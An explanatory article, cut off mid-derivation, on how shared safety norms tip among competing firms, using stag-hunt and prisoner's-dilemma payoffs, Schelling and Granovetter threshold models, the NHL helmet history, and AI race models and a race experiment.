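# Tipping points in the adoption of shared safety norms across competing firms

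## Safety norms among rivals, and what it means for one to tip

Competing companies sometimes follow safety practices that take time and money and that no authority requires. Whether one company does so often depends on how many of its rivals do. Economists and sociologists study such situations with models in which each participant's choice depends on the others' choices. In some of these models, the same industry, with the same costs and technology, can end up with nearly every firm following the practice or with hardly any doing so. The shift from one state to the other can be abrupt, in which case people speak of a tipping point.

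### What counts as a safety norm

A safety norm is a costly safety practice that firms follow partly because they expect other firms to follow it and to disapprove of those that do not. The two expectations come from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In her account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people comply with a norm when they prefer to conform if others do, and believe that others will conform and approve of conforming.

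AI developers provide some current examples. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a published safety framework that explains how it looks for serious risks in its models. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the automated tests and expert reviews that OpenAI runs under this framework. Developers also test models before release. Evaluators give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and a bad result may lead the developer to add safeguards or postpone the launch. The newest practice is the embedded evaluator, an outside organisation that assesses a developer's models and practices from inside the company. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, says its embedded evaluators would have roughly an employee's access, so they could watch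 training and talk to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In October 2026 the two companies were still negotiating with evaluators over what the evaluators may publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

A law differs from a norm in that a state enacts and enforces it. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of the European Union's RoHS directive, which required electronics manufacturers to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the EU. Manufacturers that switched had little to fear from those that did not, because those that did not could not sell there. No law requires embedded evaluation, which Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered for.

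A habit is something people would do regardless of what they expected others to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning. Some testing before release is a habit in this sense. A developer with no competitors would still check that its product worked, much as a carmaker fits brakes because few people would buy a car without them. The norm covers the further testing that a firm would drop if its rivals did.

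Technical standards mostly enforce themselves. OpenAI points out that a company that makes USB connectors gains little by departing from the USB standard, because its plugs would not fit most devices. By contrast, if a developer abandons its safety framework, its model runs as well as before and may reach customers sooner.

### Two firms

Suppose two firms, A and B, each decide whether to follow a norm, such as a month of outside testing before every release. A firm's best response is the choice with the highest payoff for it, given what it expects the other to do. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. The payoffs in the table below are invented, with A's listed first in each cell and B's second.

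| | B follows | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If firm A skips the month of testing and firm B doesn't, A releases first and takes B's customers, which is worth 4 to A. If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by skipping. A therefore skips whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both skip and get 1 each, although both would have gotten 3 by testing.

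This is the prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium is the bad one, in which neither firm follows the norm, and A makes the same choice whatever it believes about B. Adoption therefore cannot tip by itself. Even if both firms started out following the norm, each would have reason to abandon it at once. Something must first change the payoffs. An enforceable contract can change them, as can a fine or the prospect of meeting the same rival many more times and facing retaliation.

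Now suppose customers notice when a firm skips the testing. If its rival follows the norm, the firm that skips still gains its head start but loses business and reputation worth 2, so its payoff falls from 4 to 2. Everything else stays the same.

| | B follows | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A skips** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better to follow if B follows (3 against 2) and to skip if B skips (1 against 0). Both firms following is an equilibrium, and so is both skipping. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only if all keep to their posts, while any one can catch a hare alone.

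A's choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If A puts the chance that B will follow the norm at *p*, following is worth 3*p* on average and skipping is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Following pays more when *p* is above one half. A rise in A's confidence from 45 to 55 per cent is therefore enough to make it follow, and if B's confidence rises in the same way, the pair moves from the equilibrium where both skip to the one where both follow.

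It matters which of the two tables describes an industry. OpenAI argued in 2019 that developers are more likely to take safety precautions if they are confident that their competitors will do the same. That is true in a stag hunt, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma more confidence would not change what they do. The same article describes companies that would prefer to compete safely but think they cannot, because someone else might beat them to market. Firms could have that fear in either game, so a firm's complaint about competitive pressure does not show which game it is in.

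### Many firms

With more than two firms, the quantity to track is the adoption share, the fraction of the group that follows the norm at a given time. Firms usually differ in how high this share must be before they adopt the norm themselves. A firm with nervous corporate customers might adopt it as soon as a tenth of the industry has, while another might wait until nearly all the others have.

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out how to add up such differences. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, first finds for each participant the number of adopters that would just bring that participant in. From these he draws a curve that gives, for any adoption that people might expect, the adoption that would result if they expected it. He sets the curve against a 45-degree line, the diagonal on which expected and resulting adoption are equal. Here is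 such a curve for an imaginary industry of a hundred firms:

| Firms expected to follow | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that then follow | 6 | 10 | 14 | 22 | 34 | 50 | 66 | 78 | 86 | 90 | 94 |

The curve meets the diagonal at 10, 50 and 90. Each is an equilibrium, because if every firm expects that number of firms to follow the norm, that number will. The equilibrium at 50 is less durable than the other two. If 60 firms followed the norm last year and every firm expects 60 again, 66 will follow it this year, then about 73, then 80, with the number rising towards 90. If the starting figure is 40, then 34 will follow it, then about 27, then 20, with the number falling towards 10.

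Adoption stays in the middle only if it is exactly 50, and even a small disturbance moves it away. The curve is steeper than the diagonal there, so if firms expect one more firm to follow the norm, more than one joins, and if they expect one fewer, more than one drops out. At 10 and 90 the curve is flatter than the diagonal, so a small disturbance dies away. The middle crossing is therefore the tipping share, an unstable point above which adoption grows towards the high equilibrium and below which it falls towards the low one. The probability of one half in the stag hunt is the equivalent threshold for two firms.

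Tipping is not guaranteed. If the numbers of other adopters that firms need are spread evenly enough, the curve crosses the diagonal only once, so there is no second equilibrium for adoption to jump to. Schelling also called his crossings "potential" equilibria. His diagrams leave out the order in which people choose, what they can see of one another's choices, and whether they can reverse their own, and any of these may decide whether a group reaches a given crossing.

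### Two meanings of "tipping point"

The political scientist Morton Grodzins took the phrase "tipping point" from physics to describe American neighbourhoods where white families stayed while few black families lived there, then left all at once when the number of black families passed a certain level. Schelling turned the idea into formal models of segregation in 1971 and later extended it to many other kinds of choices.

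Writers have since used "tipping point" for two different things. One is the tipping share, a level of adoption that firms cross when enough of them change their behaviour or expectations while costs and penalties stay the same. The other is a fold, a value of some outside condition, such as the cost of the practice or the penalty for skipping it, at which one of the equilibria disappears and the group must jump to another.

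The imaginary industry can also show a fold. If the norm becomes more expensive, so that 4 fewer firms follow it at every level of expectation, the high equilibrium falls from 90 to about 83 and the tipping share rises from 50 to about 57. An observer would see a slight decline. If the loss reaches 8 firms, the two upper crossings meet at 70. Any further rise in cost eliminates both, and an industry in which some 70 firms still followed the norm falls to zero, the only equilibrium left. This decline can start without any firm losing faith in the others, and there is no longer a tipping share that a group of determined firms could keep adoption above.

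The two payoff tables are related in the same way. Subtracting 2 from the payoff of a firm that skips while its rival follows turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. As that deduction shrinks, the good equilibrium survives until the deduction reaches 1. This is the fold, where following and skipping give the same payoff against a rival that follows. Below 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

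### The hockey helmets

Schelling's article opens with professional ice hockey players, most of whom played without helmets in 1969. Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins had just suffered a severe head injury from an opponent's stick, and *Newsweek* had asked why players did not protect themselves. One player told the magazine that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't." He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling notes that Boston television viewers knew he had not done so.

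How widely players wanted a rule is less certain than retellings suggest. According to a 2005 Taipei Times column, which Econlib attributes to the economist Robert H. Frank, players "almost always" favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. But Schelling's 1973 article mentions no ballot and relies on the remarks in *Newsweek*. In 1979, the year the National Hockey League (NHL) introduced a rule, the coach Don Cherry ridiculed it and the defenceman Doug Wilson said he played better without a helmet, according to newspapers quoted in Gray's *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule*.

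Teachers often present the hockey helmet case as a prisoner's dilemma. EconPort's *Hockey Helmet Rules Game*, a classroom exercise, has students play for two teams that each gain an edge by leaving helmets off. Professional players had more mixed reasons for going without helmets. Some believed that a helmet put them at a disadvantage, which fits the dilemma. Others spoke of vanity or feared ridicule, which weakens as more people wear helmets. According to Vintage Detroit's *A short, heads-up history of the Hockey helmet*, Frank Mahovlich of the Detroit Red Wings admitted that players who had put on helmets had been called "chicken". A rule can remove that stigma by itself. Schelling observes that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires.

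Later events fit the stag hunt rather better. When Detroit's coach made helmets compulsory for his own team in the late 1930s, while the rest of the league played bareheaded, his players abandoned them one by one. *Helmet holdouts* (Barry, 2019) reports that by 1978–79, the last season before the league's rule, only about 30 per cent of players still went without. If going bareheaded had been the best response whatever others did, most players would not have been wearing helmets before the rule. Adoption also stayed high after the league made helmets optional for 1992–93, hoping that fans would recognise its stars on television. *The NHL's five most memorable gimmicks from the 1990s* (The Hockey News) relates that, apart from five veterans who already played bareheaded, only one player took his helmet off, and he put it back on after between three and ten games.

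A simpler explanation also accounts for much of the shift to helmets. Helmets became lighter and more comfortable during the 1970s and 1980s, and more players came up through junior leagues that required them. By 1992, wearing one may have been the better choice regardless of what other players did. When Brett Hull played without a helmet in the 1993 All-Star Game, he said doing so in the regular season would be too dangerous and did not mention what other players would think. Sarah Wise and Scott compared a model of peer influence, which included a helmet mandate for new players, with helmet use they had counted in footage of NHL games. The model reproduced the eventual dominance of helmets but not the wide swings in adoption along the way.

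## How one firm's safety changes what safety is worth to its rivals

Some hockey players had reasons for not wearing helmets that weakened as more of the others wore them. Many costly precautions work differently. When its rivals take more care, a firm may take more care, less, or the same amount, and adoption can tip only if firms respond by taking more.

These cases differ in a firm's gain from following the norm, which is what it earns by following minus what it earns by skipping. In the prisoner's dilemma between firms A and B, this gain was −1 whether or not the rival followed. In the stag hunt, it was +1 if the rival followed and −1 if the rival skipped. Strategic complementarity means that the gain rises as more rivals follow the norm, and strategic substitutability means that it falls.

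Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, write the two-firm case in general form. Let a firm earn *a* if both firms follow the safety norm, *b* if it alone follows, *c* if it alone skips the norm and *d* if both skip. If the firm thinks its rival will follow with probability *q*, it expects to earn more by following when *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* exceeds *qc* + (1 − *q*)*d*. When *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, following is the better choice once *q* exceeds (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*), which is the tipping share for two firms.

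Askell and her co-authors list five things that make a firm readier to cooperate: more trust in the other firm, a higher *a*, a higher *b*, a lower *c* and a lower *d*. Of the payoff changes, only a higher *a* and a lower *c* add to complementarity, because they make following more attractive when the rival also follows. A higher *b* or a lower *d* makes following more attractive when the rival skips, and if *b* rises above *d*, the firm does better by following even then. An industry whose customers pay a large premium to its only careful firm could therefore become safer one firm at a time, without passing a tipping point.

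### Why care can be worth more among careful rivals

Askell and colleagues describe how a developer can improve its expected place in the race by spending less on safety to move faster. This worsens its rivals' expected places, which gives them a reason to cut their safety spending too.

Lost customers create complementarity only when falling behind hurts a firm more than pulling ahead helps it. Suppose ten customers go to whichever of two firms launches first. By skipping the test, a firm takes ten customers from a careful rival or avoids losing ten to a careless one. If gaining ten matters as much as losing ten, the temptation is the same either way, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that many AI developers have more to lose by falling behind than to gain by pulling ahead. They are startups running at large losses, and one that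 stalls may lose its investors and have to close or sell itself. Such a firm might not survive the loss of ten customers, while ten extra ones would merely be welcome, so it can risk being careful only if its rivals are careful too.

The pressure also depends on how much speed is worth. Askell and colleagues concede that being first may bring little advantage in AI, since later entrants can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

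In the stag hunt, customers punished the firm that skipped testing. Trout thinks buyers can also punish developers for everyday faults, such as chatbots inventing facts, because published benchmarks let them compare products. Developers therefore compete to reduce these faults. Buyers have much less information about the risk of a rare catastrophe, so a developer that spends money on preventing one gains no reliable advantage over its competitors.

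Customers and regulators may also judge an industry as a whole. The firms' shared reputation creates complementarity if one accident is enough to ruin it. Suppose five firms share a reputation worth 100 to each of them. A careless firm has a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident that ruins the reputation, a careful firm has no such chance, and care costs 8. If the other four firms are careful, a firm's own care saves it 10 on average, more than the care costs. If the other four are careless, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one of them will ruin the reputation, so the firm's own care saves it only 6.6 on average. All five being careful is therefore an equilibrium, and so is all five being careless. A firm gains from being careful as long as no more than two of the other four are careless.

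After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators realized how much their fortunes depended on one another. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, recounts that they came to see themselves as "hostages of each other" and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Federal regulators who could revoke licences backed the inspections, so concern for reputation may not have been enough by itself. That concern also gave the operators a motive to hide damaging information. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out, other plant owners pressed them to settle out of court.

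Staff can have a similar influence. Askell and colleagues note that employees of technology companies had already shown how much they cared about the social effects of their work. An engineer who objects to a skipped test has little bargaining power if every other employer skips it too. Once several rivals run the test, the engineer can move to one of them, and a firm that still skips it must pay more to keep its staff. But the only careful firm in an industry can recruit from all the engineers who worry about safety, and it loses some of them to each new adopter. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many engineers would change jobs over safety.

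If courts judged a firm's care by the custom of its industry, each firm that adopted a safety practice would give its rivals more reason to adopt it too. After an accident, a firm that had skipped outside testing would look negligent if most of its rivals did the testing, but not if none did. Each new adopter would therefore increase the damages that the remaining firms could expect to pay. A judge might instead decide that the whole industry had been careless, in which case following custom would protect no one. The threat of damages is also weakest for the largest disasters, because no firm can pay more than it owns. Trout, citing the economist Daniel Spulber, adds that a single industry-wide standard gives the wrong incentive to firms for which care is unusually cheap or expensive.

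### Free-riding, and why it can rule out a tipping point

Care is a strategic substitute only if rivals' care reduces what a firm gains from its own. A firm can free-ride, benefiting from other firms' care without taking care itself, even when this condition fails. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a firm free-rides on a careful rival but would be just as careless if the rival were careless too.

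Shared reputation can work this way too. Suppose no single accident can ruin it, and customers stop worrying once most firms seem careful. The first few careful firms then improve the reputation most, while a late adopter pays the full cost of its precautions to improve a reputation that is already sound. Trout warns that firms taking few precautions can profit from their competitors' higher standards, and under these assumptions the temptation to do so grows as more firms adopt those standards.

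Safety research is another example. It is expensive up front, and the results are hard to keep from rivals. Once one developer has published a way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model, the others gain little by inventing their own, so a norm of paying for such research is vulnerable to free-riding. But publication also makes testing for the behaviour cheaper for everyone, which may help a norm of testing spread.

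Where substitutability dominates, adoption has no tipping point. Suppose care costs each firm 50 and brings in 100 if no other firm is careful, with 1 less for every percentage point of adoption. At 60 per cent adoption, care brings in only 40, so some firms drop it. At 40 per cent, it brings in 60, so others take it up. Adoption therefore returns to 50 per cent from either side. If the cost rises to 55, adoption settles at 45 per cent, so a small change in cost produces only a small change in behaviour.

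In Schelling's diagram, the curve for such an industry slopes downwards, so it can cross the diagonal only once, and there is only one level at which adoption could settle. If all the firms react at once to last year's adoption figure, they may overshoot, and adoption may swing between high and low.

Askell and colleagues call games of this type anti-coordination games, and point out that a firm has less reason to cooperate when it becomes more confident that its rival will. A campaign to publicise how careful the industry had become could therefore make it less careful.

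Both forces can also operate in the same industry. Early adopters may reinforce one another while the last few firms prefer to free-ride. Adoption could then pass a tipping share and grow, but stop well short of 100 per cent.

### A race between two developers

Models of AI races show how these forces can combine. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early one, in which teams trade safety for speed. According to Askell and colleagues, the paper concludes that front-runners take more risks when a competitor is close behind. It also examines how the outcome depends on hostility between the teams and on what each team knows about its own and the others' capabilities.

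Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, turned the race into a repeated game. Two developers need *W* rounds of safe work to reach a prize *B*, and in each round they choose between safe and unsafe development. They also share a smaller income every round, in proportion to their speed. Safe work costs extra. Unsafe work is *s* times as fast, so a developer that is always unsafe finishes in *W*/*s* rounds, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is *p* for a developer that is always unsafe, and proportionally lower for one that is unsafe only some of the time. (The model also includes a chance of detection, which costs an unsafe developer its income for that round.)

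In a short race, the prize dwarfs the income from each round. Let *V* stand for *B*/*W*, the prize spread over the rounds of a safe race. Ignoring the smaller amounts, the average payoffs per round are as follows:

- Two safe developers get *V*/2 each.
- An unsafe developer racing a safe one gets (1 − *p*)*sV*, and the safe one gets almost nothing.
- Two unsafe developers get (1 − *p*)*sV*/2 each.

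All-safe is stable if no developer gains by becoming unsafe alone. This is true when *V*/2 is greater than (1 − *p*)*sV*, or equivalently when *p* is above 1 − 1/(2*s*). All-unsafe is stable if (1 − *p*)*sV*/2 is greater than the tiny payoff from being the only safe developer, which is true unless *p* is close to 1. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, both outcomes are stable for values of *p* from about two-thirds to just below 1.

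These conditions follow from the payoffs in the paper, but Han and colleagues ask somewhat different questions. They first find that developers would earn more if all were safe than if all were unsafe when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, or one third at the same speed. They then let developers imitate more successful ones, with occasional random changes of strategy. Safety tends to win only when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 0.78, which is also where the tipping share drops below one half. They call the range from 0.33 to 0.78 a dilemma zone because developers would earn more there if all were safe, but unsafe development tends to win.

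In the part of this zone where *p* is below two-thirds, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and safety would not last even if every developer started out safe. Between two-thirds and 0.78, an industry of entirely safe developers would stay safe, but unsafe developers would benefit from switching only if more than half of all developers were already safe. With five developers in the race instead of two, safety prevails only when *p* is above about 0.94, because a single unsafe developer is enough to win the race.

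Two stable outcomes are less common in a long race, where the prize is so distant that only the income from each round matters. With the paper's standard values and no detection, both outcomes are stable only when *p* is between about 0.58 and 0.70. Han and colleagues also find that in some long races developers settle on safety although they would earn more by taking risks. This comparison counts only the developers' earnings and leaves out harm to people outside the race.

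### The race as an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this race for money. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that supplies research volunteers, and 340 completed the study. Each participant played a company racing against one anonymous competitor.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player earned 1 point for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and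 players who tied got 50 each. The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that took away all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum, *p*. For one group *p* was 0.1, for another 0.6 and for a third 0.9.

The paper calculates the expected payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round. Two Safe players get 59 each, which is half the prize plus 1 point for each of nine rounds. When a Safe player meets an Unsafe one, the Safe player gets 5.4 and the Unsafe player gets 121.6(1 − *p*). Two Unsafe players get 68(1 − *p*) each. All-safe is stable when 59 is at least 121.6(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be at least about 0.515. All-unsafe is stable when 68(1 − *p*) is at least 5.4, which requires *p* to be no more than about 0.921. Both outcomes are stable when *p*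 is between these two values.

Fernández Domingos and Han note that an unstable mixture of players separates the two outcomes. They do not give its proportions, but their payoffs are enough to calculate them. If a share *x* of potential opponents is always Safe, a Safe player expects 59*x* + 5.4(1 − *x*) and an Unsafe player expects (1 − *p*)[121.6*x* + 68(1 − *x*)]. The two are equal when *x* = (62.6 − 68*p*) / (53.6*p*). The table applies this calculation to the three groups.

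| Maximum risk *p* | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Stable outcomes | Tipping share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | All-unsafe | None |
| 0.6 | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Both | About 68% safe |
| 0.9 | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Both | About 3% safe |

The complementarity in this game comes entirely from the risk of a setback. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, the gain from being Safe rises by 53.6*p*, which would be zero if *p* were zero. An Unsafe player who meets a Safe one wins the whole prize, and so has more to lose from a setback than one who ties with another Unsafe player. Complementarity does not always produce two stable outcomes. At *p* = 0.1, the gain from being Safe rises from −55.8 to −50.4 as opponents become safer, so Unsafe remains the better choice throughout.

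### What the participants did

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected participants to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 0.9 than when it was 0.6. They also expected each participant's taste for risk, which they measured by offering a choice of six gambles, to predict how often that person played Unsafe.

The results supported neither prediction. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions, from the second round onwards, by 338 participants in 172 pairs. Participants chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 0.6 and 56.4 per cent of the time at 0.9. Their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

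The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 0.1 after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model implied. This group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more often than either of the others in a simple comparison. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction.) The difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the players' earlier moves and personal characteristics. They also ran the three groups one after another, and the share of participants who were South African varied from 69 per cent at 0.1 to 23 per cent at 0.6 and 43 per cent at 0.9.

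After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that participants who had just played Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the most detailed analyses, the odds of switching were nearly twice as high. Complementarity would produce this response, but the evidence for it is weaker than this figure suggests. In the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). It is hard to separate a reaction to the last move from the general level of risk a pair has settled on, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against treating these associations as causal.

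The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is even weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This was only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and only when the analysis included the participant's first-round choice. Participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again when they were ahead. People who began with Unsafe tended to choose it more often later, though this too was only marginally significant in the most detailed analysis.

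### Why a risk of 90 per cent worked no better than 60

The two-strategy model implies that the group at a risk of 0.6 should have moved towards Unsafe and the group at 0.9 towards Safe. About 44 per cent of choices were Safe in both. If that figure is treated as the share of players who are always Safe, it is below the tipping share of 68 per cent at 0.6 and far above the tipping share of 3 per cent at 0.9. Against this mix, an always-Safe player could expect about 29 points at either risk, while an always-Unsafe player could expect about 37 at 0.6 but only 9 at 0.9. Pessimism about opponents cannot easily explain why people kept choosing Unsafe at 0.9, because Unsafe has the higher expected score there only for someone at least 97 per cent sure of meeting an Unsafe opponent.

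Participants could change their choice from round to round, which the two-strategy model leaves out. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the opponent's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these added, everyone playing Safe unconditionally is no longer an equilibrium, because someone who plays Unsafe once and then copies a Safe opponent stays half a step ahead and wins the prize at little risk. The larger model still separates the two groups. At 0.6, its equilibria consist of players who start with Unsafe, while at 0.9 the only equilibrium consists of players who start with Safe and then copy.

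The model matches the participants' behaviour only if it assumes that people imitate success weakly. At the best-fitting strength of imitation, a strategy that earns 20 points more than another has about a 55 per cent chance of replacing it when two players compare results. The paper's reference value would make replacement almost certain.

The design of the experiment makes this plausible. Each person played a single race, and any setback came after the last decision, so nobody could learn from one, whereas imitation models describe what happens after people have compared results many times. The two groups also differed less in risk than their labels suggest. A participant who chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time and won faced a setback risk of about 34 per cent in one group and 50 per cent in the other. Losing the race typically paid less than 40p, while winning without a setback paid more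 than £2, so some participants may have cared more about winning than about what they could lose afterwards.

The different make-up of the groups could have hidden a modest effect of the higher risk, although nationality did not predict behaviour in the analysis. It is less likely to have hidden a shift as large as the model implies. Inexperience seems the better explanation. An experiment could test this by having the same people run the race many times and see the setbacks as they go.

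## How adoption settles at one of several self-consistent levels

The participants in the race experiment behaved differently from one another even though they all faced the same payoffs. Firms also differ, for example in what a month of testing costs them and how much their customers care about testing. How these traits are distributed across an industry can matter as much as their averages.

### One person in a hundred

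The best-known demonstration comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) imagines 100 people in a square, any of whom might join a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. A rioter in a large crowd is less likely to be arrested, so the threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

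Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99, one each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. This brings in the person with a threshold of 1, the two of them bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

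Most firms in an industry may be willing to follow a safety practice as soon as a few others do, even if none follows it now. An observer might make the same mistake and conclude from the lack of adoption that no firm wants to follow it.

### From thresholds to an adoption curve

Granovetter uses the rule *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)] to find where a group will settle. *r*(*t*) is the share of the group that has joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than *x*. If 60 per cent have joined by now, everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less will have joined by the next period.

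Schelling's adoption curve is therefore a running total of thresholds. The imaginary industry of a hundred firms, which had equilibria at 10, 50 and 90, could have the following thresholds:

| Others that must follow first | 0 | 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 | 51–60 | 61–70 | 71–80 | 81–90 | 91–100 | Never follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

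If thresholds were evenly spread, each band of ten would contain about ten firms, and the curve would rise as fast as the diagonal. In this industry the two middle bands contain 16 firms each, so the curve is steeper than the diagonal around 50. An industry can have several equilibria only if thresholds cluster somewhere like this.

In the first riot, the curve stays one person above the diagonal all the way up. That example is so fragile because removing one person at any point makes the curve touch the diagonal.

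Granovetter's process starts with nobody taking part, and those who join never leave. In the imaginary industry, 6 firms would follow the norm at first, and the number would then rise to about 8, then about 9, and approach 10. Adoption would not reach the equilibrium at 90 from this starting point.

Granovetter also tried thresholds with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around an average of 25. When people's thresholds are similar, few people are willing to start, and the riot stays small. As the standard deviation rises, the number of rioters grows slowly to about 6, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2, and declines as the standard deviation rises further. The jump is a fold, since the two lower crossings merge and disappear, but it results from a change in the spread of thresholds while the average stays at 25. An industry might therefore tip because a few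 unusually willing firms entered it, even if the typical firm was no keener on safety than before.

### A model with costs and social influence

A threshold combines everything that affects a firm's choice into one number. The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf built a model that separates the cost of a practice from the influence of other firms, which makes it easier to see what happens when the practice becomes more expensive.

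*Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) gives each participant two options, which we can write as +1 for a firm that follows the norm and −1 for a firm that skips it. The average choice, *m*, runs from −1, when every firm skips the norm, to 1, when every firm follows it. The adoption share is (1 + *m*)/2, so an *m* of 0.6 means that 80 per cent of firms follow the norm.

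Part of a firm's payoff, its private utility, does not depend on other firms. It is *h* if the firm follows the norm and −*h* if it skips it, a difference of 2*h*. When *h* is negative, following the norm costs more than it brings in.

The firm also receives social utility, which is *Jm* if it follows and −*Jm* if it skips. When *J* is positive, the firm gets more social utility by choosing what it expects most others to choose, so firms' choices are strategic complements. A larger *J* means stronger influence. The model treats *J* as a constant, although stigma can make *J* depend on adoption.

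Finally, each option has a random term, *ε*(+1) or *ε*(−1), for everything else that might affect the decision, such as a customer's deadline or a manager's opinion. The parameter *β* measures how small these influences are. If *β* is very large, firms respond almost entirely to private and social utility, and if it is near zero, they choose either option with nearly equal probability.

A firm follows the norm when its total payoff from following is larger:

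*h* + *Jm* + *ε*(+1) > −*h* − *Jm* + *ε*(−1)

Rearranging this gives *ε*(−1) − *ε*(+1) < 2(*h* + *Jm*). The model assumes that the difference between the random terms has a logistic distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails. The probability that the difference is below any number *x* is 1/(1 + e^(−*βx*)). The probability that a firm follows is therefore

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−2*β*(*h* + *Jm*)))

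A firm chooses +1 with probability *P* and −1 with probability 1 − *P*, so its average choice is 2*P* − 1. This equals tanh(*βh* + *βJm*), where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. In a very large group the random terms average out, and the actual average choice is the same number. The firms' expectations are correct if it equals the *m* that they expected:

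*m* = tanh(*βh* + *βJm*)

Each solution is a self-consistent equilibrium.

### One solution or three

The right-hand side of this equation is Schelling's curve on a scale from −1 to 1. Its slope is *βJ*(1 − *m*²) at a solution *m* and at most *βJ* everywhere. If *βJ* is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the diagonal, so there is only one solution.

If *βJ* is greater than 1 and *h* is zero, there are three solutions, one at *m* = 0 and one on each side of it. There are still three when *h* is slightly positive or negative. If *h* moves far enough from zero, two of the solutions meet and disappear, and the remaining one has the same sign as *h*.

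They meet where the curve just touches the diagonal, so its slope is 1. This happens at the model's two folds, where *m* is *m*\* = √(1 − 1/(*βJ*)) or its negative. The corresponding values of *h* are −*h*\* and +*h*\*, where *h*\* = *Jm*\* − artanh(*m*\*)/*β* and artanh is the inverse of tanh.

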